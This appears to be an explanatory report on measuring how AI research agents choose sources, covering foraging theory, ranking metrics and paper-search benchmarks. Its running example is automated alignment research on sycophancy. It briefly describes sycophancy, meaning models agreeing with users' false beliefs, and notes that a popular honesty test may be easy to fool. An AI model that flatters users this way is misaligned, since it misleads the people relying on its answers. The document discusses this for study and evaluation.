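# Measuring how well AI research assistants choose papers, data and experts

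## What it means to choose sources well on an open problem

An AI research assistant is a language model that uses a search tool, and often other software, to look for and read material for a researcher. Part of that work is source choice, which means deciding which papers, datasets or people to use for a research task and which to leave out. Information scientists have studied how people make this decision for decades. How AI makes it now matters in practice because language models carry out long searches without a person choosing the links, and some then run experiments based on what they read.

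A request such as "find a way to make a small model less sycophantic" is an open brief, meaning a research problem that comes without any indication of which sources or solutions count as right. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's stated belief even when it is false, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents nearly this task, with Qwen3.5-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, as the one to repair. They told the agents which tests would score the repaired model, but an agent can know the tests without knowing what to read.

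Given this brief, the agent first has to decide where to look. Work on sycophancy is the obvious place, but there are others. Chen and colleagues split the search among four "librarian" agents. One covered general methods of retraining a model for safety, another the literature on the specific failure, a third the causes of the failure and the pitfalls in measuring it, and the last recent related work. Each search returns more titles than anyone could read, so the agent has to decide which papers to open and, after reading them, which to keep. It also has to choose datasets, since a retraining method needs examples to train on. A researcher might also want to ask an expert, because the person who built a sycophancy test probably knows which of its questions are unreliable and may never have written that down. The agent also has to decide when to stop searching, even though the next paper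 could always be a useful one.

Sources that do not look relevant are hard to judge. Partway through the work on sycophancy, one of the agents updated the shared survey with an entry on catastrophic forgetting, which is a model's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new behaviour. That literature is not about sycophancy, and a search for the word would probably have missed it. But the rules of the exercise disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and a model that small has little ability to spare. A technique for limiting forgetting could therefore determine whether a method for reducing sycophancy was usable.

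### The loop of a search agent

A search agent is a language model that issues queries, reads results and decides its next step by itself. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce its options to three actions: search, fetch and stop. *AgentIR* (2026) describes each turn as a piece of written reasoning, then an action, then whatever comes back. On the sycophancy brief, the loop might run like this:

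1. The agent reads the brief and writes down a first thought, perhaps that models learn to flatter because human raters reward agreement.
2. It sends a query to a search engine. Back comes a ranked list, and for each result the agent sees a title, an address and a snippet of text.
3. From those few cues it guesses which result deserves a full reading and fetches that page. If the whole list looks poor, it writes another query instead.
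4. The text of the page joins the agent's history, meaning everything it has asked and seen so far. Its next decision depends on that history.
5. The agent goes round again until it chooses to stop, and then gives its answer along with the evidence it collected.

In *CORE* (2026), a system that manages what a search agent sees during long searches, the model decides for itself when to stop. After each new batch of evidence, it judges whether to answer or keep searching, guided by its standing instructions. None of the agent's three actions lets it consult a person, so an agent with only these tools can name an expert, but a human has to contact them.

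### When the searcher must decide what counts

Unlike the open brief, a request to "find papers since 2023 that reduce sycophancy with synthetic training data and test the result on at least two benchmarks" supplies the relevance criterion, the rule a searcher uses to judge whether a source is worth keeping. The search may still be laborious, because checking a stated condition can require reading a paper in full, as Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSPIRE*. But each paper either meets the conditions or doesn't, and an agent can tell when it has found one that does.

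On an open brief, the agent has to form its own rule for which papers to keep. If it suspects that the fault lies in the training data, it should keep papers on building better data. If it suspects that the model represents the right answer internally but fails to give it under pressure, it should keep papers on reading and editing a model's internal activity. Either hunch is defensible at the time of the search.

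Ding and colleagues express this with a little probability theory. At step *t* the agent spreads its belief over several hypotheses *z* about what kind of work will prove relevant, giving each a probability q_t(*z*). The worth of a paper *d* is then its relevance under each hypothesis, weighted by how likely the agent thinks that hypothesis is:

u_t(*d*) = Σ q_t(*z*) × r(*d*, *z*), summing over the hypotheses *z*

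Suppose an agent gives the training-data hypothesis a 70% probability and the internal-suppression hypothesis 30%. A paper on editing internal activity has relevance 0 under the first and 1 under the second, so its expected relevance is 0.3, and the agent skips it. The agent then reads something that shifts its probabilities to 40% and 60%. The paper's expected relevance is now 0.6, so a sensible agent would go back for it even though the paper itself hasn't changed.

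The same beliefs also shape the next query, so a bad early hunch both steers the search away from useful papers and leads the agent to reject the ones it finds anyway.

All of this applies to people too. *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface* (Bates, 1989) objected to the standard model of the time, in which a person has one fixed need, states it in one query and receives one set of results. Even experiments that let users give feedback on the first results assumed that the need stayed the same. Bates argued that in real searches each new find can change the question, and people gather what they need a piece at a time, as if picking berries. Besides searching by subject, they follow footnotes backward, look up who has cited a paper since, read straight through the volumes of a central journal, scan neighbouring shelves and check what else an author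 has written. A search agent can imitate most of these methods with its search and fetch actions, though it may not try them.

### Neighbouring skills

A research report can be poor for many reasons besides poor source choice, and poor query writing is the hardest of these to separate from it. Yu and colleagues list "ineffective queries" among the errors of search agents, meaning queries that are too broad for the task or that repeat a failed query with a word changed. An agent with this fault never sees the good papers, however well it would have judged them. Another agent may write excellent queries and then open the wrong results. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge show how a document can match a query and still be useless to the searcher. In their example, a search about red wine and heart attacks matches a sentence about a speech that had at its *heart* an *attack* on the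 wine lobby over drunk driving. On an open brief, query writing and source choice can never be fully separated, because the agent's idea of what matters also shapes its queries.

Summarising sources comes after choosing them. An agent can retrieve the right evidence and then fail to use it, or fill a gap in its report with claims that none of its sources support. Yu and colleagues count both as errors, but both can happen even when the agent has chosen excellent papers. Failures of source choice include stopping the search too early, spending many steps on barely relevant pages, and relying on whichever source turned up first.

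Factual accuracy is also different from choosing sources well. An agent might describe five weak papers without a mistake, or answer correctly from memory without reading anything. Checking every sentence of a report against its citation will catch misquotations, but it won't reveal a better paper that the agent never opened.

### Scoring a reading list

Most tests of source choice compare an agent's list with an answer key, the sources that the test's makers count as correct. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto define two basic measures for this comparison in *Retrieval Evaluation*. Recall is the share of the correct sources that the agent found, and precision is the share of the agent's returned sources that are correct.

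Neither measure accounts for the order of the papers, which matters to a researcher with only one free afternoon. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places) does. In the version in the textbook section *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a paper in the key with relevance grade R is worth 2^R − 1, so grades 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 3 and 7. The scorer divides each paper's value by log₂(place + 1), which gives less credit to papers further down, and adds up the results. Dividing that total by the total for the best possible list gives a score between 0 and 1.

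In an invented example, an agent working on the sycophancy brief returns five papers. The key includes four: a central one worth 7, a useful one worth 3 and two background papers worth 1 each.

| Place | Paper returned | Value in the key | log₂(place + 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test of how often models cave to users | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | A survey of politeness in chatbots | not in key | 1.58 | 0 |
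| 3 | A method of retraining on synthetic examples | 7 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 4 | A study of forgetting after retraining | not in key | 2.32 | 0 |
| 5 | A study of how human raters reward agreement | 1 | 2.58 | 0.39 |

The agent found three of the four papers in the key, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75. It listed five papers in total, so precision is 3/5, or 0.60. The contributions add up to 6.89, with nothing from places six to ten because they are empty. The best possible list would put the four papers in the key in order of value and score 7 + 1.89 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 9.82, so nDCG@10 is 6.89/9.82, or about 0.70.

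Swapping the first and third papers raises nDCG@10 from 0.70 to 0.90 and leaves recall and precision unchanged. Adding five useless papers at the bottom of the list halves precision to 0.30 but leaves nDCG@10 at 0.70. An agent that pads its lists or ranks its best paper too low can therefore look better than it is when judged on one measure alone.

The fourth row is troubling. The paper on forgetting may be the most useful source on the list, for the reason given earlier, but it gets no credit because whoever wrote the key did not think of it. All three measures depend on the quality of the key, and on an open brief, where two reasonable hunches lead to different reading lists, any single key will leave out something worth reading.

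### Research taste and automated alignment research

Research taste is judgment about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods or experiments to try. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. *TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, splits taste into a strategic part (what to work on) and a tactical part (how to go about it), and argues that a model with good taste gets more insight from the same computing power because it picks the right experiment to run. Choosing sources is part of taste by definition. It might also be a convenient way to estimate the rest of taste, since an agent can produce a reading list in minutes, while finding out whether a research direction was good may take months. That only works if skill at choosing papers goes with skill at choosing problems and methods, which is far from obvious, since some well-read scholars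 have dull ideas.

An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes and tests ways to make AI models behave as intended. The agents that Chen and colleagues built read a shared survey of the literature, choose a method, train a small model for about half an hour, receive a score and start again. With feedback that quick, trial and error can make up for careless reading, so source choice might not matter much. Many alignment problems have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the field involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so a body of research can look compelling yet contain serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice. An agent that skips a paper showing that a popular honesty test is easy to fool could then miss the only evidence that would have exposed the error.

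### What different kinds of evidence could show

Information foraging theory holds that searchers adapt to gain as much valuable information as they can for their effort. This offers a standard for when to move on or give up, if someone can quantify both the value and the effort. Literature-search benchmarks that state their criterion can test whether an agent finds and recognises what a user has described, but not whether it would have thought of the right description. Tests that begin with an open problem and score the agent's choices against later citations are closer to the real decision. A high score means that the agent picked papers that later researchers built on, but a low score could mean that its idea was different rather than worse.

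An experimenter can check a choice of data more directly, by training a model on the data and seeing whether it improves. A similar test is rarely practical for people, so auditors instead compare the experts a language model recommends with records of who works in the field. This can expose invented names and lopsided lists, but it doesn't show whether talking to any of those experts would have helped. To find out what causes a choice, an experimenter can change a single cue, such as the prestige of a paper's author, and hold everything else fixed. Records of real searches lack that control, but they show what people and agents do when nobody has arranged the material for them. They usually come with no answer key for judging whether the choices were good. Testing whether better reading leads to better research takes a separate experiment, in which otherwise identical agents get different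 things to read and somebody compares the research they produce.

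## Foraging theory: when to move on, what to skip and which cues to trust

One standard for judging a searcher comes from biology. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied biologists' equations for animals looking for food to people looking for documents. A blackbird stripping a bush and a researcher working through search results both find what they want in clumps and lose time moving between clumps.

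Pirolli and Card, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted to design software that made good use of a reader's time. They used equations to describe what a perfectly adapted searcher would do, without assuming that people solve equations while browsing. An experimenter can then see how close real searchers come to that ideal.

*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) divides the theory into three models. The patch model covers how long to stay with one cluster of sources, such as a result list or one paper's references. The diet model covers which sources to pursue and which to ignore. The scent model covers how a searcher guesses a source's value from cues such as its title.

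### The rate of gain

All three models rest on one ratio. Let G be the total value of the information that a searcher gains, T_B the time spent between patches and T_W the time spent within them. The rate of gain is

R = G / (T_B + T_W)

If G counts useful papers and the times are in minutes, R is useful papers per minute. The theory's central assumption is that searchers make R as large as they can.

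Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a report for the Canadian military on how its intelligence analysts search, sets out the next step. Suppose that all patches are alike. A searcher takes t_B minutes on average to reach one, spends t_W minutes in it and gains g from it. Write λ for 1/t_B, the number of patches the searcher reaches per minute of travel. The total gain is then λ × T_B × g, and the total time within patches is λ × T_B × t_W. Putting both into the ratio and cancelling T_B gives

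R = λg / (1 + λt_W)

Biologists call this Holling's disc equation. If a researcher needs five minutes to find each reference list, spends three minutes on it and gets two useful papers from it, λ is 0.2 and the rate is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25 papers a minute. Dividing two papers by eight minutes gives the same answer. The equation becomes more useful once patches run dry and sources differ in quality.

### When to move on

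Most patches do run dry. The first results in a ranked list are usually the best, and later papers tend to repeat earlier ones. Let g(*t*) be the number of useful papers a searcher has found after *t* minutes in a patch, and let τ be the time it takes to reach a new patch. If all patches follow the same curve, the rate of gain is

R(*t*) = g(*t*) / (τ + *t*)

The best time to leave is when R(*t*) stops rising. Setting its derivative to zero gives

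g′(*t*) = g(*t*) / (τ + *t*)

The left side is the rate at which the patch yields papers at that moment. The right side is the average rate over the whole search, including travel. A searcher should therefore leave when the current rate falls to the average. A student's average mark works the same way, rising with each new mark above it and falling with each one below.

This is the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. It also applies when patches differ: the searcher should leave each patch when the rate of return there falls to the average for the whole environment, which means staying longer in richer patches.

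Take a patch with ten useful papers, of which a searcher has found 10(1 − e^(−*t*/10)) after *t* minutes. The current rate is e^(−*t*/10), which starts at one paper a minute and falls steadily. If a new patch is five minutes away, the searcher should leave when

e^(−*t*/10) = 10(1 − e^(−*t*/10)) / (5 + *t*)

Trying a few values shows that the two sides are equal at about 8.6 minutes, or at about 4.2 minutes if a new patch is only one minute away.

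| Minutes in the patch | Useful papers found | Current rate (per minute) | Average rate, new patch 5 minutes away | Average rate, new patch 1 minute away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 8.6 | 5.8 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 7.8 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

A searcher who leaves each patch after 8.6 minutes misses more than four of its ten papers but finds about 25 papers in an hour, against about 19 for someone who stays in each patch until only one paper remains. Both figures assume that there are always new patches and that their papers don't overlap. A test that measured recall on a single result list would wrongly rank the second searcher higher.

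The exact minute hardly matters, though. With the five-minute trip, leaving after 6 minutes or after 12 still gives an average of 0.41, about 3% below the best. Such a small difference makes the rule easier to follow but harder to test.

Pirolli and Card applied the theorem to Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large collection into about ten clusters and showed typical words and a few titles from each. The user picked some clusters, and the program pooled them and sorted again. It listed the titles within a cluster in no useful order, so the thirtieth was as likely to be relevant as the first. The rate of finding relevant titles therefore didn't fall as the user read down the list, and a user who was right to start a cluster had no reason to leave it partway through. Pirolli and Card reasoned that if the program put the titles most likely to be relevant first, people would gain information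 faster and leave each cluster sooner.

The same reasoning applies to a search agent. It can issue a new query within seconds, so its trips between patches are short. It should sample more result lists than a person in a library would and spend less time on each, provided that its new queries return new papers.

### What to skip

A searcher also comes across sources that are relevant but may not be worth the time. The diet model treats this as the problem of a predator that meets several kinds of prey and has to decide which to chase. Give each type of source *i* a value g_i, a reading time t_i and an encounter rate λ_i, which is the number that turn up per minute of searching. A searcher who reads every source of the chosen types and ignores the rest gains

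R = Σ λ_i g_i / (1 + Σ λ_i t_i), summing over the chosen types

Suppose type A is careful experiments and type B is rambling discussion threads. Each A is worth 6 and takes 3 minutes to read, and the searcher finds 0.1 of them per minute of searching. Reading only A yields 0.6/1.3, or 0.46 per minute of searching and reading. Each B is worth 2 and takes 4 minutes to read, so it yields 0.5 per minute of reading. Since that is slightly more than 0.46, the searcher should read the threads too.

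If A instead turns up 0.2 times per minute, reading A alone yields 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. The threads are as good as before, but the searcher should now skip them, because each one takes four minutes that could go toward finding the next experiment. Skipping them is the better choice whenever A turns up more often than once every nine minutes.

How common the threads are makes no difference to this decision. To see why, write the rate from A alone as N/D. Adding B changes it to

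(N + λ_B g_B) / (D + λ_B t_B)

This is larger than N/D only if g_B/t_B is larger than N/D, a condition that doesn't depend on λ_B. When A is plentiful, reading threads lowers the overall rate from 0.75 to 0.70 if they turn up 0.1 times per minute, and to 0.61 if they turn up 0.5 times per minute. Pirolli and Card compare this to junk mail. If a type of letter isn't worth opening, receiving more of it doesn't make it worth opening. The rule also implies that a searcher should read either every B or none.

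On an open brief, whether a source is worth reading therefore depends on what else is available. A mediocre survey may be worth an hour in a field with six papers but not in one with six thousand. An answer key that gives the survey a fixed grade doesn't account for that difference.

Slides by Kang and Cui, *Information foraging, interface design, and human factors*, describe one test of the diet model on people. Adults from Xerox and Stanford used Scatter/Gather to collect articles on set topics, and the experimenters counted how many clusters they chose to pursue. For hard topics, with an average of 46 relevant documents in the collection, people chose 1.38 clusters on average and the model predicted one. For medium topics, with 303 relevant documents, they chose 1.63 and the model again predicted one. For easy topics, with 865, they chose 2.25 and the model predicted two. People were choosier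 on harder topics, as the model implied, but on average they chose more clusters than it predicted at every difficulty level, and their average for medium topics was closer to two than one.

### Which cues to trust

Both rules require the searcher to estimate a source's value before reading it, usually from only a title, a snippet or the text of a link. Pirolli and Card called the information in such cues "scent", by analogy with an animal following a trail.

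Fu and Pirolli (2007) built *SNIF-ACT* (Scent-based Navigation and Information Foraging in the ACT architecture), a computer model of how people follow scent on the web. ACT is a general computer model of human thought. In their example, a person looking for information on medical treatments for cancer sees a link containing the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". None of these words is in the request, but most people would still consider the link promising because such words often appear near "medical" and "cancer" in ordinary writing.

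SNIF-ACT calculates this association from word counts in large collections of text. The strength S_ji between a link word *j* and a goal word *i* is very nearly their pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than chance would produce. The scent of a link adds up these strengths:

scent = Σ_i Σ_j W_j S_ji, summing over the goal words *i* and the link words *j*

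The weight W_j represents attention to each link word and shrinks as the link gets longer, so adding words can't raise a link's scent without limit. Fu and Pirolli chose the attention settings after some exploration, but they took the word associations from general text, so they could not adjust those to fit the people they studied.

The model then turns scent into a probability of clicking. In the first version, the chance of choosing a link is proportional to e^scent. For three links with scents of 2, 1 and 0, the chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fourth link with a scent of 2 appears on the page, the first link's chance drops to 40%, though its own scent hasn't changed.

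Fu and Pirolli tested this version against recordings of four people doing two tasks. One task was to find a set of posters for the film *Antz*. The other was to find out when a comedy troupe would perform at a university in Louisiana, and to get a photograph of the group. The recordings covered keystrokes and eye movements, and the participants thought aloud. At each step, SNIF-ACT ranked all the links on the page, and the researchers compared its ranking with the person's choice. Where the two differed, the simulation followed the person to the next page, so its mistakes could not build up over a search.

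In 91 link choices, people picked the scent model's top-ranked link 19 times and its second-ranked link 15 times. They picked the top-ranked link of a rival model, which ranked links from the top of the page to the bottom, twice and its second-ranked link three times. Scent clearly influences what people click, but the scent model's top-ranked link accounted for only about one choice in five, so the model can't reliably predict a single click.

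The evidence on when people leave a website is weaker. If they follow the patch rule, they should leave when the site's scent falls below what they expect elsewhere. The average scent dropped on the last page before people left, and some participants remarked at that point that they were having no luck with the site. But there were few departures, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

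The second version of Fu and Pirolli's model evaluates links one at a time and selects one that seems good enough, given what it has processed so far. It fitted data from 74 people better than the first version or the model based on position did. Those participants stayed on one website for the whole task, so the data could show when people turn back from a page but not when they leave a site.

A further problem for research is that scent in SNIF-ACT measures how closely words are associated with a goal, not how good the source is. A badly run study with "sycophancy" in its title would have a strong scent for the brief about reducing sycophancy. The paper on catastrophic forgetting would probably have a weak one, and its title would attract only searchers who already knew why forgetting matters.

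### When the goal changes

In Bates's berrypicking account, searchers gather information piece by piece, and what they want often changes along the way, unlike someone looking for film posters, who wants the same thing throughout. Foraging models can easily represent the piecemeal gathering, since any animal empties a patch that way, but a changing goal is much harder to include.

*Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists the assumptions of the standard patch model in biology. The forager knows all the relevant quantities, recognises each type of patch on arrival and makes no use of information it picks up while foraging. The last assumption may be a tolerable simplification for a bird, but it fits researchers poorly because they read mainly to use what they learn.

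Suppose the agent in the worked example has been skipping discussion threads because it values them at 2 each. It then reads an experiment that makes their subject look important, and raises the value of each thread to 8. A thread now yields 2 per minute of reading, as much as an experiment does, so by its new values the agent should have read the threads it skipped. Yet each skip was correct by the values it held at the time. Someone scoring the search has to decide which values to use. Scoring by the final values penalizes the agent for learning, while scoring by its beliefs at each step would excuse an agent that held on to a foolish idea throughout the search.

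People also turn to different kinds of patch as their goals change. Bates argued that effective searchers switch methods as their needs shift, so a theory of searching should cover much more than database queries. Bates cites a survey that asked social scientists where they got the references for the journal articles they used. Over 87% said they got them only occasionally, rarely or never from abstracting journals, the printed forerunners of search databases. Following footnotes was far more popular, at 69%. A reference list is a patch that someone who knows the subject has already sorted, which may explain its appeal to readers who cannot yet describe what they need.

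Pirolli and Card knew that the simple models left this out. They wrote that a source is valuable only in relation to the task behind the search, and that this value often changes over time. They also built a more elaborate version that recalculates the best next action as a deadline approaches and the searcher collects more documents. But the searcher's goal stayed the same, because this version used topics for which experts had already marked the relevant documents.

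Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, treat berrypicking and foraging theory as compatible. Berrypicking describes the experience of a search, and foraging theory describes the time and effort it takes and the benefits it brings. They also argue that generative AI is changing search itself. A person can now "plant" a prompt, have a system grow the material and then weed out the errors, much as early humans moved from gathering food to farming it. An AI research assistant that searches the literature still does much of the foraging, however, but out of the user's sight, and the user gets a finished result with little indication of which parts of the literature the assistant skipped.

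### Turning the theory into a score

A ranking score such as nDCG@10 is calculated as if every reader's attention fades in the same way down the list, whatever they find. Azzopardi, Thomas and Craswell (2018), in *Measuring the Utility of Search Engine Result Pages*, used foraging theory to model readers more realistically. A reader in their model becomes more likely to stop after finding enough, or when the results yield too little for the time spent on them.

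Let γ be the reader's gain so far and κ the time spent so far. The reader has a target gain T and tolerates a minimum rate A. After each result, the chance of continuing is the product of two terms:

C_goal = 1 − 1 / (1 + b × e^(k(T − γ)))

C_rate = 1 / (1 + b × e^(k(A − γ/κ)))

The number *k* sets how strictly the reader follows the two rules, and *b* shifts the overall chance of stopping. Azzopardi and colleagues set T to 0.2, A to 0.1, *b* to 0.25 and *k* to 10 to represent a casual web searcher. If the first result is worthless, this reader has a 39% chance of going on to the second. If it is excellent, with a value of 1, the chance is below 0.01%. A page's score is the sum of the gains a reader would have collected by each possible stopping place, each weighted by the chance of stopping there.

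Researchers tested the foraging measure on about 673,000 Bing result pages for 1,000 popular queries. Paid judges rated the linked pages for relevance, and a statistical model estimated how long people spent on each type of result. A news item, for example, was estimated to take 5.62 times as long as an ordinary web result. On average, the foraging measure assigned a probability of 0.76 to the user's actual stopping point, taken to be the last click. The best conventional measures, which are based on the assumption that everyone looks only at the first result, reached 0.49. A version of discounted gain over the top ten results, the idea behind nDCG@10, reached 0.33.

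Either half of the stopping rule alone does almost as well as the full rule, with 0.73 for the target and 0.71 for the rate. We therefore can't really tell from these data whether people stop because they have enough or because the page has become unrewarding. Popular web queries are also very different from research. Many people in the sample were looking for a particular site, and almost all of them clicked only on the first one or two items.

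A subtler difference from Charnov's theorem is that Azzopardi and colleagues compare the reader's *average* rate so far on the page with the average elsewhere, while the theorem uses the *current* rate. The two may hardly differ on a short page, but they diverge in a long search. In the earlier example with a five-minute trip, the current rate falls to 0.42 after 8.6 minutes, which is the right time to leave. The average since arriving in the patch takes more than 20 minutes to fall that far, because a good start keeps it high long after the patch has become poor. A searcher who waited that long would gain about a fifth less overall. Anyone using this measure on a research agent would have to correct for this delay.

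Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026) reduce a long search to two actions in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*. The agent can "select", which means examining the next unread document in a list it already has. It can also "spawn" a new list, for instance by writing another query, and examine the first document in it. In foraging terms, selecting from the current list is staying in the patch and spawning is travelling to a new one, though Huo and colleagues draw on the mathematics of sequential decisions rather than on biology.

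Each action produces one judgment of one document and a reward *r* for whatever it reveals. The score for the whole search is

Σ w(*t*) × r_t, summing over the steps *t*

The weight w(*t*) determines how much early finds count. For a single list with the logarithmic weights from nDCG, the formula gives ordinary discounted gain. If the weight is 1 up to a fixed budget and 0 afterwards, the formula counts the relevant documents the agent finds within that budget. An evaluator can thus compare how different systems choose between staying and moving on.

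Huo and colleagues tested four search strategies on a standard set of topics, using each strategy with four retrieval methods. One language model judged documents and another wrote new queries. The simplest strategy was to read down a single list of results. The second was to move to a new list after finding five irrelevant documents in the current one, and never go back. The third was to do the same until a quota of new queries ran out, then return to what was left in the old lists. The fourth was to write a batch of queries at the start and switch among their results, giving priority to any list that had just produced a relevant document.

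When the agent had to stop after a run of irrelevant documents (20, 30 or 50 in a row), switching among a batch of lists gave the highest recall for every retrieval method. It also used more judgments, since a relevant document in any list restarted the count. Reading down a single list was the least efficient strategy. The results suggest that an agent need not leave a patch for good, because it can keep its old lists open and return to them without the flight back that a blackbird has to make. But the switching strategy also differed in writing all its queries at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from being able to return. The choice of retrieval method mattered about as much as the choice of strategy.

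Foraging theory can also supply the reward for training an agent. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, point out that an agent rewarded only for correct answers gets no credit for a good search that ends in a wrong answer. Their system, InForage, gives partial credit for useful finds and a penalty for long searches:

reward = β^max(0, T − 2) × (answer score + α × coverage)

Here T is the number of steps, coverage is the largest share of the necessary documents that the agent had gathered, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.9 (invented values), an agent that takes six steps, finds three of four necessary documents and answers wrongly earns 0.25 instead of nothing. If it finds all four and answers correctly, it earns 0.98. But an agent that answers correctly from memory after two steps, without finding any of the documents, earns 1.00. A badly set penalty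 for aimless searching can therefore discourage necessary searching too.

Agents trained with this reward did better than the alternatives on several sets of factual questions, including ones that require linking evidence from different pages. For Pirolli and Card, "scent" came from cues in the environment, but Qian and Liu use the term for the agent's own reasoning and queries, which lead it to better or worse documents. InForage therefore tests whether rewarding useful finds produces a better searcher, not whether the agent reads titles and snippets the way people do.

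### Who supplies the value?

All these calculations need a value for each source, and in each case somebody supplied it in advance. Pirolli and Card told their participants to collect as many relevant documents as possible, so each relevant document counted as 1. Azzopardi and colleagues paid judges to grade web pages. Huo and colleagues needed a relevance judgment for every document the agent examined. The coverage term in InForage requires a list of the documents that lead to the answer. People made these lists by recording 500 searches by hand, each linking at least four separate claims.

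Bryant explains the difficulty with Pirolli's shopping example. If a price-comparison site shows that a product costing X dollars is available elsewhere for Y, the information is worth X − Y, less the cost of looking. Few tasks have such a convenient measure of information's value. Military analysts often have to gather information to work out what the problem is, and they rarely get useful feedback on their choices because the outcomes become known only long afterwards.

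Researchers similarly have to choose what to read before they know how useful it will be. A paper on catastrophic forgetting is worth a great deal if the eventual method turns out to damage the model's other abilities, and almost nothing if it doesn't, but the agent has to decide whether to read it before anyone has run the experiment. The agent also can't simply add up the values of separate papers, as the diet model does. Two papers that report the same result are worth little more than one, while a method and the study that exposes its flaw may be far more valuable together than apart.

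Maximising the average rate of gain may also be the wrong aim when missing a single paper can ruin a project. Pirolli and Card noticed that professional market analysts shared information to reduce the chance of missing something important, and compared them to hunters who work in groups and accept a smaller average catch in return for fewer days without food. A team of search agents with overlapping coverage might likewise be a sensible precaution, even if it looks wasteful when judged by its rate of gain.

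Some predictions of foraging theory can be tested without knowing exactly what the next paper would be worth. If new searches require more resources, a well-adapted searcher should stay longer in each patch. If excellent papers become easier to find, it should become choosier about the rest. An experimenter can study whether an agent stops sensibly by changing either condition and checking whether the agent's behaviour shifts in the predicted direction.

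## Paper-search tests that state what counts as relevant

Makers of literature-search benchmarks often write the conditions for relevance into the query. The correct papers are those that meet every condition, regardless of how interesting they are.

An agent taking these tests doesn't have to decide what counts as relevant, which is the hardest decision in an open brief. It still has to find a few papers among millions, read them closely enough to check that they meet the stated conditions, and decide when it has found them all.

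### One query from start to finish

Du, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval*, built PaSaMaster-Bench, a set of 244 search tasks from 38 scientific disciplines. One task concerns federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. The user wants empirical studies in which hospitals jointly trained AI models on medical images. The studies must be no older than 2023 and no newer than October 2025, and only three journals count: *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, *Nature Communications* and *Nature Medicine*. Such a task goes through five steps:

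1. An expert in the field writes the request in ordinary language and breaks it down into a checklist. Here the items would cover the training method, the hospitals, the images, the type of study, the journal and the date.
2. The benchmark's makers run the request through several kinds of search to gather a broad pool of candidates. They use language models with web access, ordinary web search and PaSaMaster, their own search system.
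3. Experts check every candidate against every item. An experiment from 2022 fails on its date, and a review from 2024 fails because it isn't an empirical study. Only papers that pass every item enter the answer key.
4. The agent receives the request, without the checklist or the key, and returns a ranked list.
5. The scorer compares the first twenty papers on the list with the key.

Suppose the key for this query has eight papers and the agent finds four of them in a list of twenty. Its recall is 0.50 and its precision is 0.20. Even an agent that found all eight would have a precision of only 0.40 if it listed twenty papers, so low precision on this test is partly due to the list being longer than the key.

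In the second step, experts can only approve papers that some search has returned, and one of those searches was PaSaMaster's own. A paper that only a rival system can find would count as an error, which favors PaSaMaster by an unknown amount.

### Where the queries and keys come from

Expert checking is expensive, so other benchmark makers hand much of it to language models. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven research tests from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). One of them, PaperFindingBench, has 333 search queries. In 242 of these, the user describes the content of the papers. These 242 came from the logs of two search tools and from earlier datasets, and the makers favoured queries that their own system, Asta Paper Finder, had handled badly. Another 43 involve only facts such as venue, date and citations, and 48 refer loosely to a single known paper.

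A short program can compute the full answer key for queries about venues and dates, but nobody knows every relevant paper for a query about content. A language model therefore turns each content query into a list of criteria, and a model then judges each paper against them using passages that the agent supplies as evidence. An agent that picks a good paper but quotes the wrong passage may get no credit for it.

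Recall also requires the total number of relevant papers. Bragg and colleagues estimate this by running several lenient versions of Paper Finder, pooling the results and multiplying the size of the pool by a number between 2 and 10. If R is the estimated recall and N is the nDCG, which rewards putting relevant papers first, the score for a query is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × R × N / (R + N)

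Suppose the pool has 20 papers and the multiplier is 3, giving an estimated total of 60 relevant papers. An agent that returns 60 papers, 15 of them relevant, has an estimated recall of 0.25. With an nDCG of 0.8, it scores 0.38. With a multiplier of 6, the same list would score 0.22. Comparing two agents on the same queries is still fair, but a score of 0.40 doesn't mean an agent found 40% of the relevant literature.

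Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarQuest*, automated the queries as well. They started from a pool of over 1,000 computer-science topics and had a language model, Qwen3-Max, write queries with four kinds of research intent:

- Method-oriented queries seek papers that use or study a particular method.
- Setting-anchored queries name a task, dataset or experimental setup.
- Comparison-based queries seek papers that compare methods or results.
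- Scope-controlled queries set boundaries, often by excluding something.

Several language models read each candidate paper's title and abstract and scored it as a mismatch (0), a partial match (1) or a strict match (2). Only strict matches entered the answer key. Three experts then re-scored a sample of 450. They agreed with 86% of the strict matches, but judged that 8% of the partial matches were actually strict, so an agent can lose credit for a correct paper.

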